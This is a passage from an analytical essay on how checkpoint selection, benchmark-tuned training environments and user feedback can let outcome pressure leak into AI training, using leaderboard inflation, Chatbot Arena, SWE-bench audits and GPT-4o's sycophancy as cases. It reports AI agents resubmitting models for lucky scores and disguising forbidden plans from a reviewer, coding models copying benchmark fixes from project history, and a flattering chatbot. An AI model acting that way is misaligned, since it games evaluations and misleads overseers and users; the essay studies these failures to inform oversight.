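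Instead of choosing a single checkpoint, some developers merge several by averaging their weights. The model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is an average of the last six pretraining checkpoints, with recent ones counting more. According to its developers, merging consistently gave a stronger model than any of the six. Merging doesn't always help. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the developers compared 22 merges with a checkpoint they had already selected, and kept the checkpoint. Merging can also still involve selection, since one of the 22 merges averaged three checkpoints that the developers had picked for their evaluation results.

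*PragReST* (2026), a method for teaching models to understand implied meaning, uses a more interesting rule for anyone who wants to restrict outcome rewards. Its developers choose the checkpoint that earns the most training reward on new questions, so the choice favours only what training already favoured. The coding company could similarly have supervisors score the next step that each checkpoint proposes in a fixed set of situations. The situations would have to be fixed because, if each checkpoint worked through whole tasks, the choice would again depend on a longer horizon, favouring checkpoints whose early steps made their later steps easier to approve.

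### An inflated score or a different model

The selected checkpoint's score is probably too high because of luck. The checkpoint may also really differ from the other candidates, in ability or in habits. Only that difference matters for the restriction on rewards.

Suppose the checkpoints' true abilities have a standard deviation of τ, and luck adds an error to each score with a standard deviation of σ. If both are normally distributed, the highest of forty scores will be, on average, 2.16 × √(τ² + σ²) above the mean. On average, a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead comes from true ability.

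If σ = 1.5 percentage points and the checkpoints hardly differ (τ = 1), the winner leads the average by 3.9 points, but only 1.2 of them are real. If τ = 3 instead, the winner leads by 7.2 points, and 5.8 are real. A habit that has a 0.2 correlation with true ability would strengthen by about 0.24 standard deviations in the first case and 0.39 in the second. So a noisier benchmark inflates the winner's score more while changing the released model less.

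In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much scores on public rankings are inflated by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%, a score estimated to be about 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

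The researchers checked the method by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. First-place scores were off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. This is good evidence that winners' scores are inflated, and it suggests that a developer choosing between two close candidates often picks the luckier one.

Checkpoints from one company are more alike than models from different companies, so luck creates smaller differences between their scores. If forty checkpoints all fail the same questions, an unusually easy set of questions raises all their scores equally. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how large a lead a developer that privately tried several variants needs to show that its model is better than a rival's. Under a range of assumptions about how alike the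 variants are, 27 related variants require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones.

How similar the candidates look depends on how the score is calculated. Yang and Chen compared five fine-tuned versions of one small model on two benchmarks. When all the questions were pooled, the versions' results had a correlation of about 0.9. But many rankings average the benchmark scores, and for that average the correlation was only 0.46. The smaller benchmark, which had 1,319 mathematics problems to the other's 14,042 general questions, contributed 91% of the random variation in the average. A developer could therefore think the candidates are too similar for luck to matter, even when chance on a small benchmark largely determines the winner. However, when Yang and Chen assumed that whole subjects varied instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92.

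They also examined 394 pairs of neighbours on a public ranking of open models. In 391 of them, the gap was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even assuming that nobody had tried other variants in private.

### What happens when developers reuse a test

Luck can inflate a developer's score much more if they use earlier scores to decide what to try next than if they only pick the best of many attempts. Suppose someone enters a contest with 500 yes-or-no questions and submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. The best set will score about 57%. But if the entrant reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then answers each question by a majority vote of all 1,000 sets, the result will score about 87%. The entrant still knows nothing about the subject and would get about 50% on new questions.

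In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues studied this kind of reuse, in which each evaluation on the test set depends on earlier scores. One remedy is to add a little random noise to every score. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) explains that this noise allows quadratically more evaluations in the worst case. Ignoring constants, a test set that could safely be used 100 times could then be used 10,000 times.

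Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a remedy for contests. The ranking shows an entrant a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. An entrant who submits random guesses then usually can't tell a set that scores 52% from one that scores 48%, and so can't pick the better sets to combine by majority vote. The protection is weaker if one entrant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts and to 1/ε³, where ε is the acceptable error. With 27 accounts, the contest would need 27 times as many questions or would have to accept three times the error.

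In practice, researchers found less damage than this theory had led them to fear. Two studies used new test sets for well-known collections of labelled images, built by closely following the original procedures. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) found that the best models had an even larger lead over older ones on the new images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) found that accuracy fell on the new images, but that each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one. Later models therefore lost less accuracy than earlier ones, when they should have lost more if they had merely adapted to the old test. The study attributes the fall to slightly harder images. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing public rankings in contests on the platform Kaggle with results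 on a final test that entrants couldn't reuse.

One explanation is that researchers tend to look only at whether they have beaten the best model so far, which is roughly the information the Ladder would give them. Another is that the models were similar and made many of the same mistakes, so comparing them revealed little about the test set's quirks.

These replications show that the improvements were real, which is reassuring about scores but not about the restriction on rewards. If choosing by score had only picked out lucky results, it couldn't have changed what the models did. How much of the improvement came from choosing is still unclear, because researchers were also inventing better designs.

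A new test set also can't expose a trick that works on both the old set and the new one. Suppose every task in a coding benchmark leaves the hidden tests in a neighbouring folder. A replacement benchmark built by the same procedure would leave them there too. A checkpoint that looks in that folder would do well on both, so a statistical comparison of its scores would show no overfitting.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

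The best-known case of choosing among many versions involves Chatbot Arena, a public ranking now called Arena. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The ranking gives each model a strength π and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). It reports these strengths as scores, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

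Singh and colleagues found that some companies were testing several unreleased models there at once and could keep the results private. Between January and March 2025, they counted 10 private models from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on the ranking for vision models, bringing its total to 43. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same ranking.

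The paper estimates the gain from picking the best variant partly by simulation, but it reports the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. The estimated gain therefore depends on how much the variants are assumed to differ.

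They also ran a small real experiment, submitting the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between, which shows that luck alone can move a model several places. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. That gap might reflect a real difference, but the margins of error overlap, so it could also be luck.

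LMArena, which runs the ranking, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimates that testing 50 variants raises the winner's score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the excess disappears as new votes come in. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good models would score about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points.

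Much of the disagreement arises because Singh and colleagues' simulation includes true differences between variants, while the operator's figure covers only luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the operator's side, makes this distinction and argues that true differences are no problem, since helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. LMArena likewise says that any sizeable gain must come from a better model. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but it also means that votes help determine which behaviour reaches the public, which is the main issue for a restriction on rewards.

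Arena's rules now deal with the inflated score. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies may still test several variants, but the score of a model tested before release stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Those votes correct the score but don't change which variant the company chose to release. Arena's *FAQ* presents users' influence on model selection as a benefit, telling them that their votes can affect "which models move forward". Like Meta, OpenAI tested a model on the ranking before release, entering GPT-5 under a codename, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

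Private testing also gives companies data. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. On a test built from Arena prompts, the copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a rival, while the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena points out that a language model judged the Arena-based test, so the gain might not carry over to human voters. The gain also came from training on the data, so a company that only picks a checkpoint wouldn't get it.

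### The two versions of Maverick

A version of a model that does well with voters can behave quite differently from another version of the same model. One example is Llama 4 Maverick, one of the models Meta released after its private tests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that an "experimental chat version" reached second place. It fell to fifth when the ranking adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. The ordinary version, which Meta had released to the public, later entered the ranking far lower. A social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

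The gap is too large to be mostly luck, so the two versions did differ. But Meta had deliberately tuned one of them for conversation, and we can't tell from this case how much choosing among 27 variants added to the difference. The public release also lacked the style that voters liked. Arena now requires companies that want an early listing to confirm that they will release the same model they tested. This makes the ranking a better guide to released models, but it also means that the traits that win votes reach users.

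*Paritok-4B* is a smaller but clearer example of checkpoint selection making a real difference. Its five candidates came from the last part of a single training run, yet they behaved differently enough that only one passed all the workload tests. The developers chose that one and avoided the fault in the final checkpoint. Selecting this way could also favour a bad habit if the tests rewarded it.

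The evidence for inflated scores is much stronger than the evidence about behaviour. Xu and colleagues measured inflation on many benchmarks, and both sides of the Arena dispute accept that it exists. Checkpoints differ in ways that matter to users, but none of these studies measured whether choosing by score makes a model more likely to cheat or to plan beyond the horizon of its training.

### Varying the number of checkpoints

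A larger version of the experiment under view four, which compares a random checkpoint with the best scorer, could measure this by varying how many checkpoints the best scorer is chosen from. Researchers would save 100 checkpoints from each of twenty approval-only runs and score every checkpoint on half of a benchmark's tasks. They would then draw many random groups of 1, 5, 10 and 40 checkpoints from each run and keep the highest scorer in each group. Testing several group sizes needs no extra training, because the groups can reuse the same checkpoints.

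Scoring each winner on the other half of the tasks would show how much of its lead was real. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a similar check for models trained to report on their own hidden behaviour. The researchers randomly split 100 prompts in half 200 times, each time choosing a checkpoint on one half and scoring it on the other. In six of seven settings, the checkpoint that won most often was the one they had used for their main results.

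The researchers would also need to measure habits, such as loosening tests or searching neighbouring folders, in projects built differently from the benchmark. If larger groups raise only the score on the first half, the comparison is selecting checkpoints that got lucky. If they raise the score on both halves while the habits stay the same, it is selecting checkpoints that are better at programming. If view one is right, the habits will also increase, and the increase will be greater in larger groups.

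One variation of the experiment would draw each group from different runs, which would show whether neighbouring checkpoints are too alike for the choice to matter. Another would choose winners by approval in fixed situations, following the *PragReST* rule, which would show whether choosing by results is responsible for more cheating. If cheating becomes more common when winners are chosen by benchmark score but not when they are chosen by approval, the company could keep comparing checkpoints and change only the score it uses.

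## Tuning training environments to agentic benchmarks

An agentic benchmark scores multi-step work with tools, such as repairing a program. The company picks a checkpoint once per training run, but its engineers may run a benchmark every few days, and each time they can change what the next model practises, even if every reward in training is still an approval reward. Whether restricting training to approval rewards still achieves anything depends on what they change and how they decide which changes to keep.

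### One turn of the loop

Suppose the coding assistant fixes 260 of a benchmark's 500 bugs. The engineers read the 240 failed attempts and sort them by cause. The assistant ran out of steps in 90, edited the wrong file in 60, fixed the bug but broke something else in 50, and misread the bug report in 40. The engineers start with the largest group and build 1,000 practice tasks from other projects, each requiring a long repair. Approvers still score each step before it runs. After retraining, the assistant fixes 285 bugs, so the engineers keep the new tasks and move on to the attempts where it edited the wrong file.

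The company could also buy the tasks from an outside supplier and name the benchmark it wants to improve on. If it reorders only from suppliers whose tasks raised the score, the suppliers become part of the loop. They may know even less than the engineers about why a batch of tasks worked.

Let φ stand for everything the engineers can change, including the tasks, the example solutions and the guidelines for approvers. Training searches for weights θ(φ) that earn high approval in environment φ, while the engineers search for the φ that gives the highest benchmark score, *B*(θ(φ)). A restriction on reward type applies only to the search for weights.

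What φ includes determines how far the engineers' search can steer the model. They can't steer it much if they can change only the number of tasks, but if they can change the approvers' guidelines, they can change which behaviour earns a reward. Suppose the guidelines give credit for exploring a project before editing it, and the engineers try 0, 1 and 2 points. As the credit increases, the assistant lists more folders and finds the hidden tests more often, and the share of bugs it fixes rises from 52% to 54% to 57%. The engineers keep the 2 points, and they can justify this because good programmers do look around before they edit. From then on, training reinforces listing folders, although no approver has seen what a step led to.

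This weakens one of the doubts about view one, that a habit has to arise again in each new run because engineers copy settings and not behaviour. The habit probably will arise again if one of those settings rewards it.

### SWE-bench

The best-documented target of this kind is SWE-bench, which dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each task comes from a problem that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. Its own fix must pass tests that failed on the old code, without breaking tests that already passed. The model doesn't see these tests.

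Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because the tests rejected correct fixes or the description left out something the tests required. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three engineers per task, and kept 500 of the tasks as SWE-bench Verified. Developers came to routinely report their scores on it when they released a model.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible, so it audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three separate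 problems, but the description covers only one.

That percentage works out to about 82 tasks with bad tests, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If a model fails all of them, they account for a third of its failures when it scores 50%, 55% when it scores 70%, and 82% when it scores 80%. Engineers who tune a training environment by studying failures therefore find mostly real weaknesses at first, but mostly bad tests as the score rises. At that point, an environment that raises the score further may do so by teaching the model to guess what a bad test checks for.

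Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the whole six-month rise, though OpenAI doesn't report how many of them earlier models had solved. Such leaks can happen without anyone aiming at the benchmark, because the projects are public and their code ends up in pretraining data.

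OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In July it withdrew that recommendation too, after the audit it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The two audits compare as follows:

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, public part |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 500 | 731 |
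| Rise in the best score | 74.9% to 80.9% in six months | 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Tasks found to be flawed | About 82 | 200 by AI agents with a researcher's final judgement, 249 by engineers |

Some tasks in Pro are too easy because their tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the main flaw for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. Roughly another 23% to 25% of the benchmark had overly strict tests, missing requirements or a misleading description. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable.

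A model would score about 75% to 77% if it solved every task except those that a sound solution could not reliably pass. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 25 or so of those tasks. It may have guessed well from the conventions of the surrounding code, remembered the original fix, or found a copy of it.

There is some evidence that models copy solutions to benchmark tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models were taking solutions from the projects' change histories. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, describes a test by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful repairs. When Cursor sealed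 the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, most of the copying was unnecessary, because retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score and the model lost only 14 when it couldn't retrieve them.

Looking up the fix in a project's history is much like the coding assistant's habit of listing neighbouring folders. Each step looks reasonable, since programmers often read a project's history. A team that tuned its training environment to SWE-bench Pro would have found that leaving the history readable, or approving its use, raised the score.

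The SWE-bench case doesn't show that any team tuned its training environments to the benchmark. Models improved at programming in those eight months, developers trained them on more long coding tasks, and copying contributed something, but OpenAI doesn't separate these causes. The habit could just as well have come from outcome rewards in training. The audits do establish that the benchmark gave points for the wrong behaviour, and that the developers who relied on it took months to find out.

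### When AI systems run the loop

AI systems can read far more failed attempts and start far more training runs than people can. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built a version of the loop that runs without people and recorded what happened. The procedure is much the same as the coding company's, but it targeted failures such as deception, giving in to a user's mistaken opinion, and obeying instructions hidden in a document, rather than programming failures.

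Five agents, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research and a ranking of everything the team had tried, proposed a training method, and wrote the code. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the questions.

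The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

so a model that went from 40% to 70% had closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean is zero if any one of its terms is zero, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third earned nothing.

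For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the researchers had hidden from the agents. Gains carried over much less when the agents had only one benchmark to aim at. In one such run, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on its target, a test of resistance to hidden instructions. On two other tests of the same weakness, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. Chen and colleagues repeated this with three teams of eight agents, each aiming at a different benchmark for refusing harmful requests. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but on average the winning methods hardly changed scores on the benchmarks their teams hadn't seen.

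Tuning training environments to one benchmark may teach a model little beyond that benchmark. This is bad for the developer, but it also limits the harm, because a model that has learned only the surface of a test hasn't changed much elsewhere. Tuning them to several benchmarks produces changes that carry over to new situations, and these could include unwanted habits if the benchmarks reward them.

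The agents' methods also did harm that the loop didn't detect. Every method had to pass a check that it didn't damage the model's general ability, including its ability to follow precise instructions. The check used a few hundred questions and would miss a drop of less than about 11 points. Instruction-following fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them, but every drop was small enough to pass the check.

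The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures that people worked on, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison is therefore mostly evidence that running many trials helps. A team that tests ten changes to its training environment each month would need 15 months to make 150 attempts.

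150 decisions to keep or discard a method convey at most 150 bits by the measure used under view two, far less than a run of reinforcement learning. But an agent that has read the literature proposes methods that are already likely to work, so a few bits can be enough to pick out a good one. Later attempts also build on earlier ones. When the researchers stopped the agents from reading each other's results, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap on one failure instead of 23.3%, although the researchers ran each condition only once.

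Another experiment by the same researchers comes closest to tuning a training environment. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and allowed it to change only the training data. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one contained about 2,400 examples and raised the checkpoint's score on an automated audit of all ten failures to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Some of the 65% is due to luck, because Sonnet 5 used the same audit to choose among the datasets. Even so, a score-guided search over training data alone produced a large change in a production model's behavior.

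### Less human understanding

In the agents' loop, people no longer read each attempt. Chen and colleagues tried to make up for this by having each agent write a short paper before training, without results, that explained its method and why it should work. Another model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they didn't match. The agent couldn't edit the paper afterwards, so it couldn't invent a reason once it knew the score.

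The researchers also checked the records of all 1,601 methods for signs of cheating and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In 10, an agent built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in 8, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some of the 39 involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three in its ranking.

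Chen and colleagues treated imitating a benchmark's format as cheating. The coding company's engineers do something similar when they build practice tasks that resemble the failures, but most people would consider that a normal part of their job. Chen and colleagues could be this strict because their agents never saw the benchmark questions, whereas the company's engineers read every failed attempt.

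*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. Chen and colleagues consider their own task safer in this respect because benchmarks, not human opinions, determine whether a method works. For view three, however, that is a reason to worry, because the results can then shape the next model without any human judgement.

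AI companies say they already hand over a good deal of development to AI systems. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimates that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

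Anthropic calculated and reported these figures itself, using internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The 26% also covers all kinds of research and development, so we can't use it to work out how often Claude chooses training tasks by benchmark score.

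Judging by Anthropic's monitoring figures, people see little of this activity. About 30,000 agents worked at any one time on its main internal platform. Each week, automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 records of their work for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. The monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so even those 50 reviews wouldn't normally show why a change to a training environment had raised a score. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has also become the bottleneck in writing software at Anthropic, so the company has a reason to do less of it.

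An outside assessment followed in November, after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. METR is very unsure of that share, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

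METR cautions that its measure of progress may overstate how much models have improved because it relies on tasks that are easy to verify. Tuning training environments to benchmarks would produce larger gains on these tasks than on others, but so would ordinary progress if easily verified skills are easier to teach.

### The case for ordinary engineering

People who see no problem with the loop can point out that engineers in every field test a product, look at what broke and fix the cause. A failed benchmark task serves the same purpose as a bug report. The coding company's engineers built tasks that required long repairs because they had read 90 attempts that ran out of steps, and they could have predicted which attempts would improve. A rule against this would stop developers from learning from their mistakes.

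OpenAI's audits support this defence. The engineers who read the "get_annotation" task concluded that the test was wrong, whereas a loop guided only by scores would have kept any training environment that made a model better at guessing such names. Careful reading led OpenAI to give up the benchmark instead of trying to raise its scores on it. The results from Chen and colleagues also support the defence, because even a search guided by scores found methods that worked on unfamiliar tests, provided it had to do well on several benchmarks.

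But a model that has really improved can still have a bad habit. With the history sealed, Opus 4.8 Max still solved 73.0% of the tasks in Cursor's test, so it could program well even though it also copied. Careful reading can catch such a habit, but it takes a lot of work. OpenAI needed at least six engineers for each of 138 tasks, plus another team to check the flaws they reported, and it did this review only after progress had slowed.

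The defence is therefore convincing for changes that somebody has understood and checked, but it weakens as the number of changes grows. Farquhar and colleagues describe a scale for approval, and a team can gradually move along it from predicting what will help to keeping whatever scored well, without deciding to.

### Records and experiments that could tell the two apart

A log of the changes a team discarded would reveal more than a log of those it kept. Suppose the coding company's engineers write down, before each of 40 changes, which failed attempts it should repair, and they end up keeping 15. If 13 of the 15 repaired the intended attempts, the engineers mostly understood what they were doing. But the log of discarded changes might include 10 that also repaired the intended attempts without raising the overall score. In that case, the engineers were using the score to decide what to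 keep, and their explanations only determined what they tried.

The log should also show how many changes an AI system proposed, whether a person read any of the attempts before the company adopted a change, and which benchmarks the team consulted. Chen and colleagues ranked methods on one group of benchmarks, used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leaders, and kept an automated audit out of both decisions. As a similar precaution, the company could set aside one test that nobody uses to choose anything.

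An experiment could measure the leak directly by planting a shortcut. Researchers would leave the hidden tests in a neighbouring folder throughout a benchmark without mentioning it. Several teams would start from the same model and the same approval guidelines, and each could make 30 changes to the training environment. Some teams would read the failed attempts but never see a score, others would see only scores, and in the rest an AI system would see both and run the loop by itself. Afterwards the researchers would test every model again with the folder removed.

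If teams that read attempts gained 8 points and lost 1 when the folder was removed, while teams that saw only scores gained 12 and lost 7, the shortcut would be entering training through the scores. If all the teams lost about 1 point, tuning by score would look much more like ordinary engineering, at least over 30 changes. Running the AI-led teams for 300 changes as well would show whether that holds when trials are easy to run.

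The researchers should also compare each team's approval guidelines at the start and the end. If listing a neighbouring folder earned nothing at first and 2 points after 30 changes, results have altered the reward, even if the trained model hasn't found the tests yet.

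## Training on user feedback and product tests

Once the coding assistant has users, the company can train on their reactions or use those reactions in A/B tests to choose between finished versions. A rule that allows approval rewards and forbids outcome rewards has to classify each reaction as one or the other, but a thumbs-up can be either. A thumbs-up for a poem is approval, because the reader has seen everything there is to judge. A thumbs-up for code is approval if the user hasn't run the code yet, but may reflect an outcome if they have.

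### When a reaction is an outcome

A user's reaction depends on an outcome if it could change when the user gets exactly the same answer but things turn out differently afterwards. Otherwise, it is approval.

| Reaction | Usual delay | Would it change if the same answer had turned out differently? | Main weakness as a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate thumbs-up | Seconds | Seldom, unless the user has already tried the answer | Favours whatever looks good |
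| Edit accepted | Seconds or minutes | Not if the user only reads the edit, but yes if the user runs it first | Favours edits that are easy to wave through |
| Return the next day | A day | Yes | Doesn't separate usefulness from dependence |
| Subscription kept | A month | Yes | Also depends on price, habit and rival products |

When users react later, a reply's results have had more time to affect their reaction, but the reaction is also less like a judgement of that reply. Someone who opens the app on Tuesday isn't approving a particular answer from Monday. A subscriber who gets 30 replies a day receives about 900 between monthly renewals, so a renewal is nearly useless for scoring any one of them. The company can still compare renewal rates between two versions of the model. It therefore makes sense to train on quick reactions and use slow ones to choose between versions, which is roughly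 what OpenAI did in 2025.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

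OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted mixture of reward signals that measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

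A small change in the weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer loses 0.1 points on the main signal and gains 0.3 on user ratings. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery changes the total by −0.08 + 0.06 = −0.02, so training discourages it. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the change is −0.07 + 0.09 = +0.02, and training encourages it. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish its own.

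Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests in its release process measured sycophancy. An A/B test suggested that the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI also had experts talk to the model at length, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. It released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and a week later it called this the wrong decision. By then it had changed the model's standing instructions and gone back to an earlier version.

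Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, gave more detail on how the company chose the update, after interviewing more than 40 current and former employees for the *New York Times*. Engineers had made many versions, and tests of intelligence and safety narrowed these to a handful for an A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate of return had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

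The two accounts differ about the warning. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. On either account, the impressions of people who had read the answers were more accurate than the figures, which supports view three. The case also illustrates the weakness in view two. Picking one of five versions conveys only 2.3 bits, but HH's flattery didn't have to arise by luck, as an elaborate scheme would, because training on ratings had already made it likely. Neither account describes how sycophantic the rejected versions were, so we can't tell whether the A/B test made the problem worse or merely failed to catch it.

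OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. These changes put human judgement ahead of results. But in its first post on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That promise moves away from restricting outcome rewards. Measuring satisfaction over several weeks may discourage flattery that people tire of, but it also favours anything that keeps them content for that long, which could include dependence.

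The rollback was also partial. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and the version OpenAI restored was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before. A less flattering model, GPT-5, replaced it in August. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Usage therefore remained a business target, though this doesn't show that it determined which later versions OpenAI chose.

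### Chatbots chosen for engagement

Engagement was one of several measures at OpenAI, but Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, had made it the explicit goal two years earlier. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a chatbot with 6 billion parameters that wrote four candidate replies to each message. A much smaller scoring model picked the one to show. It had learned from millions of past replies, labeled by what users did next, such as continuing the conversation or pressing a button for a different reply.

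The researchers tested three scoring models against the plain chatbot, with a separate group of new users for each, and followed the groups for 30 days.

| The scoring model predicted that the user would | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

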